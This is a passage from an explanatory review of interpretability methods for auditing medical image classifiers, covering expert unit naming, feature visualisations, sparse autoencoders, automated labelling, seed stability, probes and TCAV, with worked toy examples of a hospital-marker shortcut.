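| ResNet-152 | Fatty breast texture | Breast composition |
| VGG-16 | Pectoralis muscle | None |

The networks had learned only from labels of cancer or no cancer, so nobody had taught them to tell a spiky edge from a calcification. That some units did so anyway is good evidence that a network can form clinically meaningful features without instruction. Other units mixed several phenomena, such as masses and calcifications, and some had no clear connection with breast cancer.

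Wu and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they don't report how many of the 134 units fell into each group. They also had no control condition. Specialists might find a recognisable phenomenon in almost any set of mammogram patches, and the researchers could have measured how often that happens by including a few sets grouped at random or ranked by an untrained network.

Another weakness for certification is that a clinical lexicon doesn't list shortcuts. BI-RADS has entries for masses and calcifications but none for a hospital's marker or a scanner's contrast setting, so a unit that detects one of these would match no entry. Neither would a unit that detects harmless anatomy, such as the pectoralis muscle, or a real sign of cancer that radiologists have not yet described. Wu and colleagues planned to search the apparently spurious units for such new signs. A reviewer would have to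 search those units for shortcuts, and the patches alone may not show which units detect a shortcut.

### How much of the network the specialists saw

In their usual versions, AlexNet has 256 units in its final convolutional layer, VGG-16 has 512, and Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 have 2,048 each, for a total of 4,864. The 134 units are 2.8% of that total. This share is approximate because at least one of the Inception-v3 units came from an earlier block with 1,280 units, and the group also examined the second-to-last layer of ResNet-152. If all the Inception-v3 units came from that earlier block, the share would be 3.3%.

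Suppose that 20 of ResNet-152's 2,048 final units carry a shortcut and a specialist looks at 45 units drawn at random. Each of the 20 has a 2.2% chance (45/2,048) of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.978^20, or 64%. To reduce that to below 5%, the specialist would have to look at roughly 285 units, or 1,946 if the whole shortcut is in one unit, as the marker is in the toy network. These figures assume that the specialist recognises the shortcut on sight.

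Wu and colleagues chose some units because their top patches all or mostly contained cancer, and drew others at random. This makes some shortcuts easier to find. If a scanner leaves an artefact mainly on malignant images, a unit that responds to the artefact will have malignant top patches and is more likely to be shown to the specialists. The selection doesn't make it easier to find a cue that appears mainly on healthy patients' images and lowers the score. It also makes the agreement with BI-RADS less impressive, because malignant patches tend to show masses and calcifications whichever unit they activate most.

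In *DeepMiner*, a follow-up from the same group, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) chose units by their effect on the output. They trained a ResNet-152 to classify mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. They calculated a unit's influence on a decision by multiplying its highest response in the image by its weight for the class, then picked the twenty units that were most often influential for each class. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined these 60 units, and at least one of the two experts could name a medical phenomenon for 45.

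Choosing units this way makes much better use of the specialists' time. The 60 units, twenty for each class, are only 3% of the layer, but they fill most of the places in a list of the eight most influential units for every test image. The twenty chosen for a class fill 59% of the places for normal tissue, 70% for benign findings and 76% for malignant ones. No specialist looked at the units that fill the remaining 24% to 41%.

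The influence measure can also miss a shortcut that is spread across the image. Suppose the toy network had a third unit with a weight of 3 that responded to image contrast with a value of 0.5 in all four cells. Its mean response is 0.5, so it adds 1.5 to the score, more than the marker (1.2) or the opacity (0.8). But the measure uses the highest response instead of the mean, so it ranks contrast last at 1.5, behind the marker at 4.8 and the opacity at 1.6. This is a realistic worry because sharpness and contrast were the shortcuts in the COVIDx images.

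### Units with several meanings

So far each unit in the toy network has had one meaning. Suppose instead that one unit stored opacity plus marker and the other stored opacity minus marker (allowing negative values). With weights of 2.5 and −0.5 and the same constant, this network gives every patient the same score as the original, since 2.5 × (opacity + marker) − 0.5 × (opacity − marker) = 2 × opacity + 3 × marker. No performance test could distinguish the two networks, even though neither unit in the second one represents lung opacity or the marker alone.

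Bau and colleagues similarly mixed the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They replaced the units with random combinations, chosen so that the rest of the network could undo the change and classify exactly as before. Network Dissection then found 80% fewer distinct concepts. Training therefore produces more nameable units than random combinations would, but a classifier doesn't need those units to classify accurately.

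Trained networks contain mixed units. *Network Dissection* shows, for example, one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units.

The top images may show only one of a mixed unit's meanings. In the second toy network, the marker produces a response of 1.6 in the sum unit. If dense haze in some other patients produces a response of 2.0, the top images will all show hazy lungs. A radiologist would call the unit "lung opacity", and the name would fit every image shown. The marker would still activate the unit in every X-ray from the first hospital, but too weakly to put those images at the top of the ranking.

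*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) presents a framework for classifying such tests. It classifies an early test, in which crowd workers judged units by the images that activated them, as a measure of recall, which is the share of a unit's strong responses that fit the name. A name as broad as "breast tissue" would have perfect recall on mammograms but would be useless to a reviewer.

### Predicting a unit's response

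Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this with everyday photographs, using the unit's top images and feature visualisations as reference material. A feature visualisation is a synthetic picture that software makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's response. Extra constraints keep the result from looking like noise.

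Feature visualisations appeal to developers because they seem to isolate the pattern a network has learned. *Optimizing and Visualizing Deep Learning for Benign/Malignant Classification in Breast Tumors* (2017) reports a synthetic image for malignancy that resembled spiculation and calls this "a significant piece of evidence validating the use of these architectures" in radiology.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic and natural reference images. Participants studied reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones (guessing would give 50%). Their correct answers were also about four seconds faster with natural images. People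 with experience of neural networks did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked as especially clear did not give significantly better results than random ones.

The test behind the 92% was easy because the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on 767 units in nine networks, and people answered about 80% correctly with natural reference images. For two of the networks, they then made the test harder by choosing strong and weak photographs with slightly less extreme responses, beginning at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Units that people had understood well in the easy version were not reliably understandable in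 the harder ones.

This is probably the most important result about top images for a reviewer. Most patients do not produce a response in the top 1% of a unit's range, and the network adds up their ordinary responses too. Specialists who name a unit from its top patches see only the part of its behaviour that people find easiest to understand.

Even the scores on the easy version of the test are somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two of the same networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently use the weakly activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to and eliminate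 one of the options.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or to describe the feature in their own words. They tested features from six vision transformers, after using sparse autoencoders to separate mixed units, and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose network that developers also adapt for medical images. But DINOv2 ranked last both on how well people located its features and on how much they agreed about what a feature was. People confidently gave some of its features names that did not fit the images.

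Features that responded in one small part of an image were much easier to understand than features whose responses were spread out. The relation was strong, but it was measured across only six networks. If it holds for medical images, specialists will have the most trouble naming image-wide cues such as blur and contrast.

People who can recognise the images that strongly activate a unit may still have little idea which part of those images causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covered in a different place, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People who saw no reference images got 60% right, presumably by guessing which part of the picture mattered. Natural, synthetic or mixed reference images raised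 this only to between 66% and 68%.

None of these experiments used medical images or radiologists. A radiologist knows far better what to look for in a mammogram than a crowd worker does in a photograph, so might do better in such experiments. The mammogram studies didn't test this, because they never asked the specialists to predict a unit's response. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) suggests that such a test would now be cheap. It describes a crowdsourced method for testing descriptions of units on more than the images that activate them most, and puts the cost of a large comparison at $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. Specialists would cost more per hour, but a developer could at least test the names that matter most to its claim.

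### Pictures that mislead

A developer could also tamper with the visualisations of a network's units. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added components to a network that behave differently for photographs and for the synthetic images the software generates while building a visualisation. They could then make a unit's visualisation show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy.

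Geirhos and colleagues don't claim that anyone has done this to deceive a regulator, and they think the scenario may rarely be plausible. They still conclude that feature visualisations are not a reliable tool for third-party audits. A reviewer could make the visualisations independently and get the same false pictures, because the deception is inside the network.

They also found a problem in an unaltered network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. But in about the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those of cat photographs than the activations of photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

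Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on any method that shows only the images producing a unit's lowest and highest responses. Suppose the responses range from 0 to 2. If a reviewer guesses 1 for any other image, the guess is wrong by at most 1. For neural networks in general, no rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. Stronger guarantees are possible under strong assumptions about the function, such as a straight-line dependence on a single input, which no image classifier satisfies.

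They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise combining it with real images. They cite later work that manipulated the top natural images as well, so real images are safer but not immune to manipulation.

### What a name can support

When specialists independently give a unit the same name and can use that name to predict the unit's responses to new patients, including moderate responses, there is good reason to believe that the network represents the pattern they named. Neither mammogram study met this standard, but both make it plausible that their networks represented features such as spiculation and calcification.

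Naming a unit is not enough to support the use claim. In a network that ends in averaging, a reviewer can calculate exactly how much each final unit adds to the score, but that amount includes the unit's response to any pattern, even those its name leaves out. In the second toy network, the sum unit adds 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 to the first patient's score. Listing this as "lung opacity: 2.0" would be wrong, because half of the unit's response comes from the marker.

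DeepMiner reports two cases in which a unit's name doesn't match its effect on the classification. The network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the most influential unit in that decision was one that the specialists had linked to calcified vessels, a benign finding. It also classified a malignant calcification as benign, and the fifth most influential unit for "benign" was one that an expert had described as a mass with calcifications inside, "very suspicious". Wu and colleagues present these cases as explanations of the network's errors, but they may equally be signs that the names were incomplete.

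A clear name does not make a unit important. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an experiment in which removing units that responded to a single class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

Names are useful mainly as evidence against the exclusion claim. If a radiologist recognises a hospital marker in a unit's top images, and the unit has a large weight for pneumonia, the developer needs to explain why. If nobody recognises a marker, the reviewer has learned little, because the specialists saw only the most extreme responses of about 3% of the units and described them with a vocabulary that has no word for the fault. More specialists could cover more units, but they would still be naming units that mix several meanings. Separating the meanings first and having software propose the names is an attempt to fix both problems.

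## Splitting activations into features and labelling them automatically

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate the meanings mixed together in a layer's units. It rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Other software can then propose a name for each feature. If both steps worked perfectly, a reviewer would have a complete, labelled list of what the classifier detects, including a hospital marker.

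### More features than units

The second toy network stores opacity plus marker in one unit and opacity minus marker in the other. The two units' responses in a cell are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Opacity moves the point in the direction (1, 1), and a marker moves it in the direction (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the rest of the network can recover either feature without interference from the other.

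A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but the network can still store a third feature, say a chest tube, in the direction (−1, 0). This direction overlaps with the other two, so a cell that contains both haze and a tube gives a confusing reading. The overlap matters little if the two rarely occur in the same place. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks store many extra features this way, and the features interfere only occasionally because most are absent from most images. A layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 directions exactly at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

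### Encoder, decoder and loss

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use the standard form of the autoencoder. The classifier stays as it is, and the autoencoder trains on activations recorded from one of its layers. If **x** is the list of responses of the layer's *d* units, the encoder turns it into a longer list **z** of *m* feature values:

**z** = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀(**x** − **b**ₚᵣₑ) + **b**ₑₙ꜀)

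The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

**x̂** = *W*ₔₑ꜀**z** + **b**ₚᵣₑ

The *W*s are tables of weights and the **b**s are constants, all of which the autoencoder learns. Each column of *W*ₔₑ꜀ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, and it penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

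For the toy network, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. The encoder computes opacity as half the sum of the two responses, the marker as half their difference, and the tube as minus the first response. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. The decoder uses the three directions given above.

| Cell contains | Activations | Opacity, marker, tube | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze of 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.08 |
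| Marker of 1.6 | (1.6, −1.6) | 0, 1.6, 0 | (1.6, −1.6) | 0.16 |
| Tube of 1.0 | (−1.0, 0) | 0, 0, 1.0 | (−1.0, 0) | 0.10 |
| Haze of 0.8 and tube of 1.0 | (−0.2, 0.8) | 0.3, 0, 0.2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.39 |

In the first three rows, the autoencoder recovers three features from two units. It also shows what each feature does to the score. The second toy network multiplies its units by 2.5 and −0.5, and applying these weights to the decoder's directions gives 2 for opacity and 3 for the marker, exactly as in the original network. (The tube gets −2.5, so it would lower the pneumonia score.)

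The method fails in the last row. Values of 0.8 and 1.0 would have reproduced the activations exactly, with a loss of only 0.18, but the encoder makes a single pass and returns 0.3 and 0.2. As a result, haze in a patient with a chest tube looks weaker than it is.

The penalty is meant to stop the autoencoder from copying the units. A copy would also reproduce the marker cell, but it would need two features with a value of 1.6 each, for a penalty of 0.32 instead of 0.16. (Many developers scale all directions to length 1, which would make the penalties 0.32 and 0.23.) The loss rewards descriptions that use few features. Researchers hope a clinician would recognise these features, but nothing in the loss refers to medicine.

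Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature values, a rule called TopK. Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested sets of features at once, so that the first few features give a rough reconstruction and the rest refine it.

### Autoencoders on medical images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent medical studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and trained autoencoders on the outputs of two general image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. BiomedParse was trained on biomedical images and DINOv3 on everyday ones. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so we can't tell from this study whether the features include signs of disease.

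Its two headline figures both come from BiomedParse. The autoencoder reproduced up to 94.1% of the variance in the activations (an R² of 0.941), and ten features recovered 87.8% of "downstream performance", meaning the AUROC for recognising anatomy. The AUROC was 0.907 with all 1,536 of the encoder's numbers, so ten features give about 0.80. The 87.8% overstates how much the ten features kept, because chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is 55% of 0.907. Measured from chance, they kept about 73% of the encoder's advantage. For DINOv3, the reported share is 82.4%, or about 61% of the advantage. These results are still impressive for ten numbers.

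*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) comes closest to examining a diagnostic classifier. Nakka started from Mammo-CLIP, an encoder trained on mammograms and their reports, with a final layer that classifies whether an image shows a suspicious calcification or whether it shows a mass. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the calcification classifier's activations and used it for both tasks. Replacing the classifiers' activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the AUROC by less than 2%. In the versions fine-tuned for each task, it fell to 0.979 for calcification and 0.855 for masses.

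Nakka then ranked the features by their average activity in images with and without the finding, kept the top ten for each class and set all others to zero. In several cases this almost restored the original AUROC. AUROC fell sharply when he instead set more than the top ten to zero and kept the rest. These results are good evidence for a use claim about a small group of features, namely that the classifiers depend on it.

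At least one feature in the group is suspicious, because feature 15699 responded to the background of the mammogram and stayed active whether or not there was a calcification. Nakka takes this as evidence that the classifier partly relies on confounding features. But feature 15699 might be harmless, because if it adds the same amount to every score, it doesn't help to separate patients. Removing it alone could settle this, since removing a group of features doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

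Where the features respond in an image is also hard to interpret. In Nakka's example images, seven of the top ten calcification features responded inside the boxes that mark the lesions in the dataset, while the mass features matched their boxes poorly. However, mean average precision, which would be 1 for perfect localisation, was higher for the ten mass features (0.17 on average) than for the ten calcification features (0.11).

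Renzulli and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a general encoder for chest radiographs, using images from the CheXpert dataset. MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, named each feature using the radiographs that activated it. It then received the name with a mix of activating and non-activating radiographs and had to pick out the activating ones. It scored at least 70% for 21 features with distinct names, but for only two of MedCLIP's original units.

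The autoencoder produced more nameable features than MedCLIP, but it also had far more features in total, and the proportion that could be named was apparently no higher. The 21 features are 0.26% of the autoencoder's 8,192, and the two units are 0.39% of MedCLIP's 512. About 30% of the autoencoder's features never responded to anything, and excluding those raises its share to 0.37%.

Several of the names combine a disease with its treatment. One feature is "severe right-sided pneumothorax" with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and three more mention a central line or a cardiac device alongside a lung condition. A reviewer needs to tell the disease from the treatment, because a classifier can use a chest tube as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. Either the autoencoder did not separate the tube from the collapse, or it did and MedGemma's label did not reflect the separation.

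The fourth network, MAIRA-2, drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report instead of classifying images. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model and, unusually, published scores for nearly all of them. Only 288 features (1.8%) had names that predicted their activity well, with an F1 score above 0.75. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that were predicted. For 7,500 features (46%), F1 was below 0.5, the level the group gives for random guessing. Bouzid and colleagues point out that other studies may look better partly because they report only their best features.

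| Study | What it examined | Source of the names | Check on the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | Two general image encoders | MedGemma | MedGemma |
| Nakka | Classifiers for two mammogram findings | The dataset's labels | The dataset's lesion boxes |
| Renzulli and colleagues | A general image encoder | MedGemma | MedGemma |
| Bouzid and colleagues | A report-writing model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

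### SemanticLens and the melanoma audit

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) go further by using automatic naming to audit models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI, the group's research institute, but the figures below are from the preprint. SemanticLens can work with autoencoder features, though the group applied it to ordinary units.

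As in the specialists' surveys, the software starts with the images that activate a unit most strongly. It takes 20 or 30, crops each to the part that activates the unit, and passes the crops to a vision-language model such as CLIP. The model turns images and text into vectors in the same space and places a picture of a ruler near the word "ruler". The average of the crops' vectors, ϑₖ, represents unit *k*.

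The reviewer writes one list of valid signs and one of spurious cues, and the model turns each description into a vector too. The software then scores how well the unit matches each list:

*a*ₖ = maxᵥ [*s*(ϑᵥ, ϑₖ) − *s*(ϑ₀, ϑₖ)]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. ϑᵥ is the vector of a description on the list, and ϑ₀ is the vector of an empty description. Subtracting the similarity to ϑ₀ removes the similarity that any text would have. Suppose a unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler", 0.27 to "irregular border" and 0.25 to the empty description, and that no other description comes closer. Its spurious score is then 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06, and its valid score is 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02.

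The last step estimates how much each unit contributes to the diagnosis. Ideally, every unit that matters has a positive valid score and a negative spurious one. If a unit matches neither list, a person should look at it.

These unmatched units are the most useful part of the audit for an exclusion claim, because they can reveal cues that nobody had listed. In a network trained on everyday photographs, some units important for the class "ox" matched none of the descriptions. The group inspected them and found units for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people among them. However, the ideal is very strict. In all 26 other classes the group audited in this network, some of the important units responded to spurious or background features.

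For the medical audit, Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to separate melanomas from other skin lesions in the public ISIC 2019 dataset. They took the valid signs from the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. A single photograph can't show how a mole has changed, so for "evolving" they used descriptions such as "bleeding" and "crusty surface". They also listed about two dozen spurious signs, including hairs, rulers, plasters, skin markings and red skin. They computed the vectors with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

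The audit found units for valid signs, such as irregular streaks and the blue-white veil that can indicate melanoma. It also found units that responded to a measurement scale bar (unit 403), a blue plaster (unit 508) and red skin (unit 272). The plaster and red-skin units contributed strongly to the answer "other", and the scale-bar unit contributed slightly more to "melanoma". None of the melanomas in the test set had a plaster or red skin, which would explain why a network might treat either as evidence against melanoma. A patient with a melanoma next to a plaster would be at risk of a missed diagnosis.

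The group tried two repairs. First they removed the 40 of the layer's 512 units that they had labelled as spurious. Then they retrained the network, leaving out images with artefacts and pasting artefacts at random onto others so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on clean images. When the group added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean test images, retraining had made the network much less sensitive to these artefacts, but removing the units had helped only slightly. With the tint, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%.

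The audit had flagged real faults, but information about the artefacts evidently also reached the diagnosis through units that it had not flagged. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who hopes to certify a classifier by finding and deleting its bad units. The tint result is less clear than the others. The red-skin unit favoured "other", so extra redness should have helped on these lesions, but a tint over the whole image also changes the colour of the lesion.

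The audit also had advantages that a reviewer might not have. The group had trained the network with an extra penalty on its activations, which their other experiments show makes units easier to interpret, and they took their list of spurious cues from earlier research on the same kind of images. Some of the descriptions overlap. For example, "blue color" is on the valid list and "blue coloured band-aid or patch" is on the spurious one.

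### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder can reproduce most of the variance in a layer and still omit the shortcut, because a rare cue accounts for little variance. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1, and a marker that appears in 1% of images shifts them by 1. The marker's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1², or about 0.01. An autoencoder that omits the marker can still reach an R² of 0.99, even if the marker determines the diagnosis for every image that contains it.

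Wesp and colleagues show that R² is a poor measure of useful content. They also trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. These reached an R² of up to 0.915, but the random network's AUROC for recognising anatomy was only 0.61 to 0.65. DINOv3 had a lower R² than BiomedParse but a slightly higher AUROC.

A more informative check is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and see whether the results change. In the configurations that Wesp and colleagues report as optimal, the sparse features kept 90.2% of BiomedParse's AUROC and 93.0% of DINOv3's. Both started at about 0.91, and they fell to 0.82 and 0.85 respectively. Nakka reports a much smaller loss of less than 2%. An AUROC can stay the same while individual patients swap places in the ranking, so a reviewer should also check which diagnoses changed and whether those patients have anything in common.

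### Retraining with another seed

An autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If it finds the features that the network uses, training it again with a different seed should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on three language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For an autoencoder trained on part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

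A newer test shows that the settings matter a great deal. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on a small language model, with three seeds per setting. They counted a feature as stable if each of the other two runs contained a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

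| Features active at once (*k*) | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% |
| 256 | 3.4% |

Matched features usually responded to the same words, so the matches were probably real. But all runs used the training data in the same order, which likely made matches easier to find. At *k* = 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Bouzid and colleagues also used *k* = 256 for MAIRA-2, but the layer they studied is eight times as wide, so the 3.4% does not apply to their features.

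Defenders of the method can reasonably cite *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable one has little effect. The paper also found that unstable features lie in regions of the activation space that reappear from run to run. Two autoencoders may therefore describe the same region with different axes, much as the two toy networks store the same information in different units. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several runs.

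This reply is more reassuring to someone trying to understand a network in general than to someone who has to certify it. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the unstable features as mostly rare and triggered by the surface form of the text. In an X-ray, the closest equivalent might be a printed word or a hospital's marker, which may have little effect on average but a large one for patients whose X-rays contain it.

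A developer can reduce the risk of missing a marker feature by training several autoencoders. If the feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, a single run misses it 70% of the time, while nine independent runs all miss it 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Lim and colleagues offer a way to find doubtful features that takes less compute. They used six statistics from a single run to predict which features were stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. Their predictor transferred well to larger models of the same family, but on a different family it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics. The predictor would need a new test on image networks, because all of these seed experiments used language models.

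### Whether the names are right

Automatic naming needs the kind of control the specialists' mammogram study lacked, such as a network with random weights. Wesp and colleagues had such a network but left it out of their naming test because it lacked "semantic structure". They had measured this structure by scoring how consistently a feature's top images show the same organs. The random network scored 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the autoencoder's settings, and DINOv3 scored 0.36 to 0.71.

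This supports their view that DINOv3's features reflect learning. The case for BiomedParse is weaker because its scores, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, overlapped with the random network's. The organ score also doesn't show how MedGemma would have named the random features. Images that activate a random feature may still share a brightness or a viewing angle, which could be enough for MedGemma to give the feature a plausible name.

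In the naming test, MedGemma described 250 features from each encoder, using five of each feature's top images and the scans' metadata. A separate copy was then given the same images and five descriptions, and had to choose the right one. It succeeded for 141 of BiomedParse's features (56%) and 170 of DINOv3's (68%), where guessing would give 20%. The test covered only the 250 features whose top images most consistently showed the same organ, about 3% of the total. Because both copies were given the same images, the test also doesn't show whether a name fits new patients.

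Renzulli and colleagues included non-activating images in their check, but when thousands of features are tested, some will score well by luck. They don't say how many radiographs each test used. If it was 50, random guessing would score at least 70% on about one feature in 300, or about 19 of the roughly 5,700 active features. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce their best feature's score of 82%, but it might explain some of the scores near 70%.

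Using the same model to name and check features also means that both steps share its blind spots. If MedGemma can't tell a collapsed lung from the tube that treats it, it will give the feature a muddled name and then confirm that name. Bouzid and colleagues avoided one such problem by giving GPT-4o only text, since other researchers had questioned whether its family of models could read chest X-rays. But GPT-4o then had to name the features of an image-reading system without any images. Its names also tended to be too broad, and many features got the same vague description, such as a comparison of current and earlier scans.

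Dreyer and colleagues tested names without relying on the model that proposed them. They labelled 200 units in each of five networks trained on everyday photographs, generated pictures of each label, and measured how strongly the unit responded. For VGG-16, the design used in the melanoma audit, SemanticLens labels scored between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the set of possible labels, while random labels scored 0.18 to 0.24. The names were much better than chance but often not the best available. On one large set of labels, two older methods scored higher than SemanticLens.

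Dreyer and colleagues defend automatic labelling by pointing out that people make mistakes too. They showed crowd workers three sets of images, two from the same unit and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The workers were right 85.6% of the time, and a comparison of the images' vectors was right more than 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers have a reason to hurry. The images were also of everyday things, so the result is weak evidence of how software would compare with a radiologist. Bouzid and colleagues add that a labelling model that reads X-rays well might find meanings in many of the features that GPT-4o could not name. The 46% therefore measures their whole procedure, not MAIRA-2 alone.

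An accurate name may describe when a feature is active but not what it does. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by adding a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's activations while it wrote a report. One feature, with an F1 of 0.86, was named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery". When they strengthened it in one report, the model added a small collapsed lung and fluid on the left side of the chest, but no phone call. The best of the well-named features they tried changed its own topic and nothing else in 11.3% of reports. The group can't tell whether the autoencoder, the names or the crude way of adding a feature was at fault.

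## Testing whether a named feature drives the diagnosis

A feature can have an accurate name and no influence on the diagnosis. Suppose the toy network has a third final unit that responds to breast tissue, with a mean response of 0.4 in the first patient and a weight of 0. The score is now 2 × mean opacity + 3 × mean marker + 0 × mean breast tissue − 1, which is still 1.0. The unit's response indicates that the patient is probably a woman, but removing the unit wouldn't change the diagnosis.

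Some popular methods show only that a network encodes a feature, which supports the presence claim but not the use claim.

### Probes and what a network encodes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input instead of the image. To train one, a researcher runs images with and without some concept, such as a pacemaker, through the network and records the activations of one layer. The probe learns a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the same weights also separate new images, the layer encodes the concept.

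Some clinical concepts are measurements, such as the size of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, handle these by fitting a regression to the activations:

*c*(*x*) = **v** · Φ(*x*) + error

Here *c*(*x*) is the measurement for image *x*, Φ(*x*) is the list of activations and **v** is the list of weights. The paper suggests that about 30 images can be enough to start with, so a reviewer could feasibly probe for many concepts.

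A probe can find a concept that no single unit represents well. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest radiographs to detect enlarged hearts, then probed them for pacemakers and for artificial brightness. In the tenth convolutional layer of a VGG16 network, a probe detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best single unit. The difference was larger in a version of the data where the group had brightened some radiographs. In the fourth layer, a probe detected the extra brightness with an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.56 for the best unit.

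Ranking images by the probe's output also revealed missing labels: some of the highest-ranked images without a "pacemaker" or "ruler" label did contain a pacemaker or ruler. The ranking can therefore help a reviewer who needs a set of images with a suspected shortcut.

Still, a probe measures only what the network encodes. Brightness can be computed directly from the pixels, so a probe could probably recover it from almost any network, including one whose diagnoses don't depend on it. A probe would also find the toy network's breast-tissue unit, even though that unit has a weight of 0.

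### Sensitivity and TCAV

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, called a concept activation vector. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score. As Graziani and colleagues explain, the software first computes the sensitivity of the score *s* for each image:

*S*(*x*) = **v** · ∂*s*/∂Φ(*x*)

The TCAV score is the share of a diagnosis's images for which this sensitivity is positive:

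TCAV = (number of images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images)

A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. In the toy network, each unit step in the marker's direction raises the output by 3, and the breast-tissue direction has a sensitivity of 0. TCAV therefore measures, in one sense, whether the network uses a concept, which a probe cannot do.

However, TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. The toy network has the same positive sensitivity to the marker for every patient, so its TCAV score is 1. The score would still be 1 if the marker's weight were 0.001 and the marker never changed a diagnosis. A reviewer needs to see the size of the sensitivities, and preferably how many diagnoses the feature could change.

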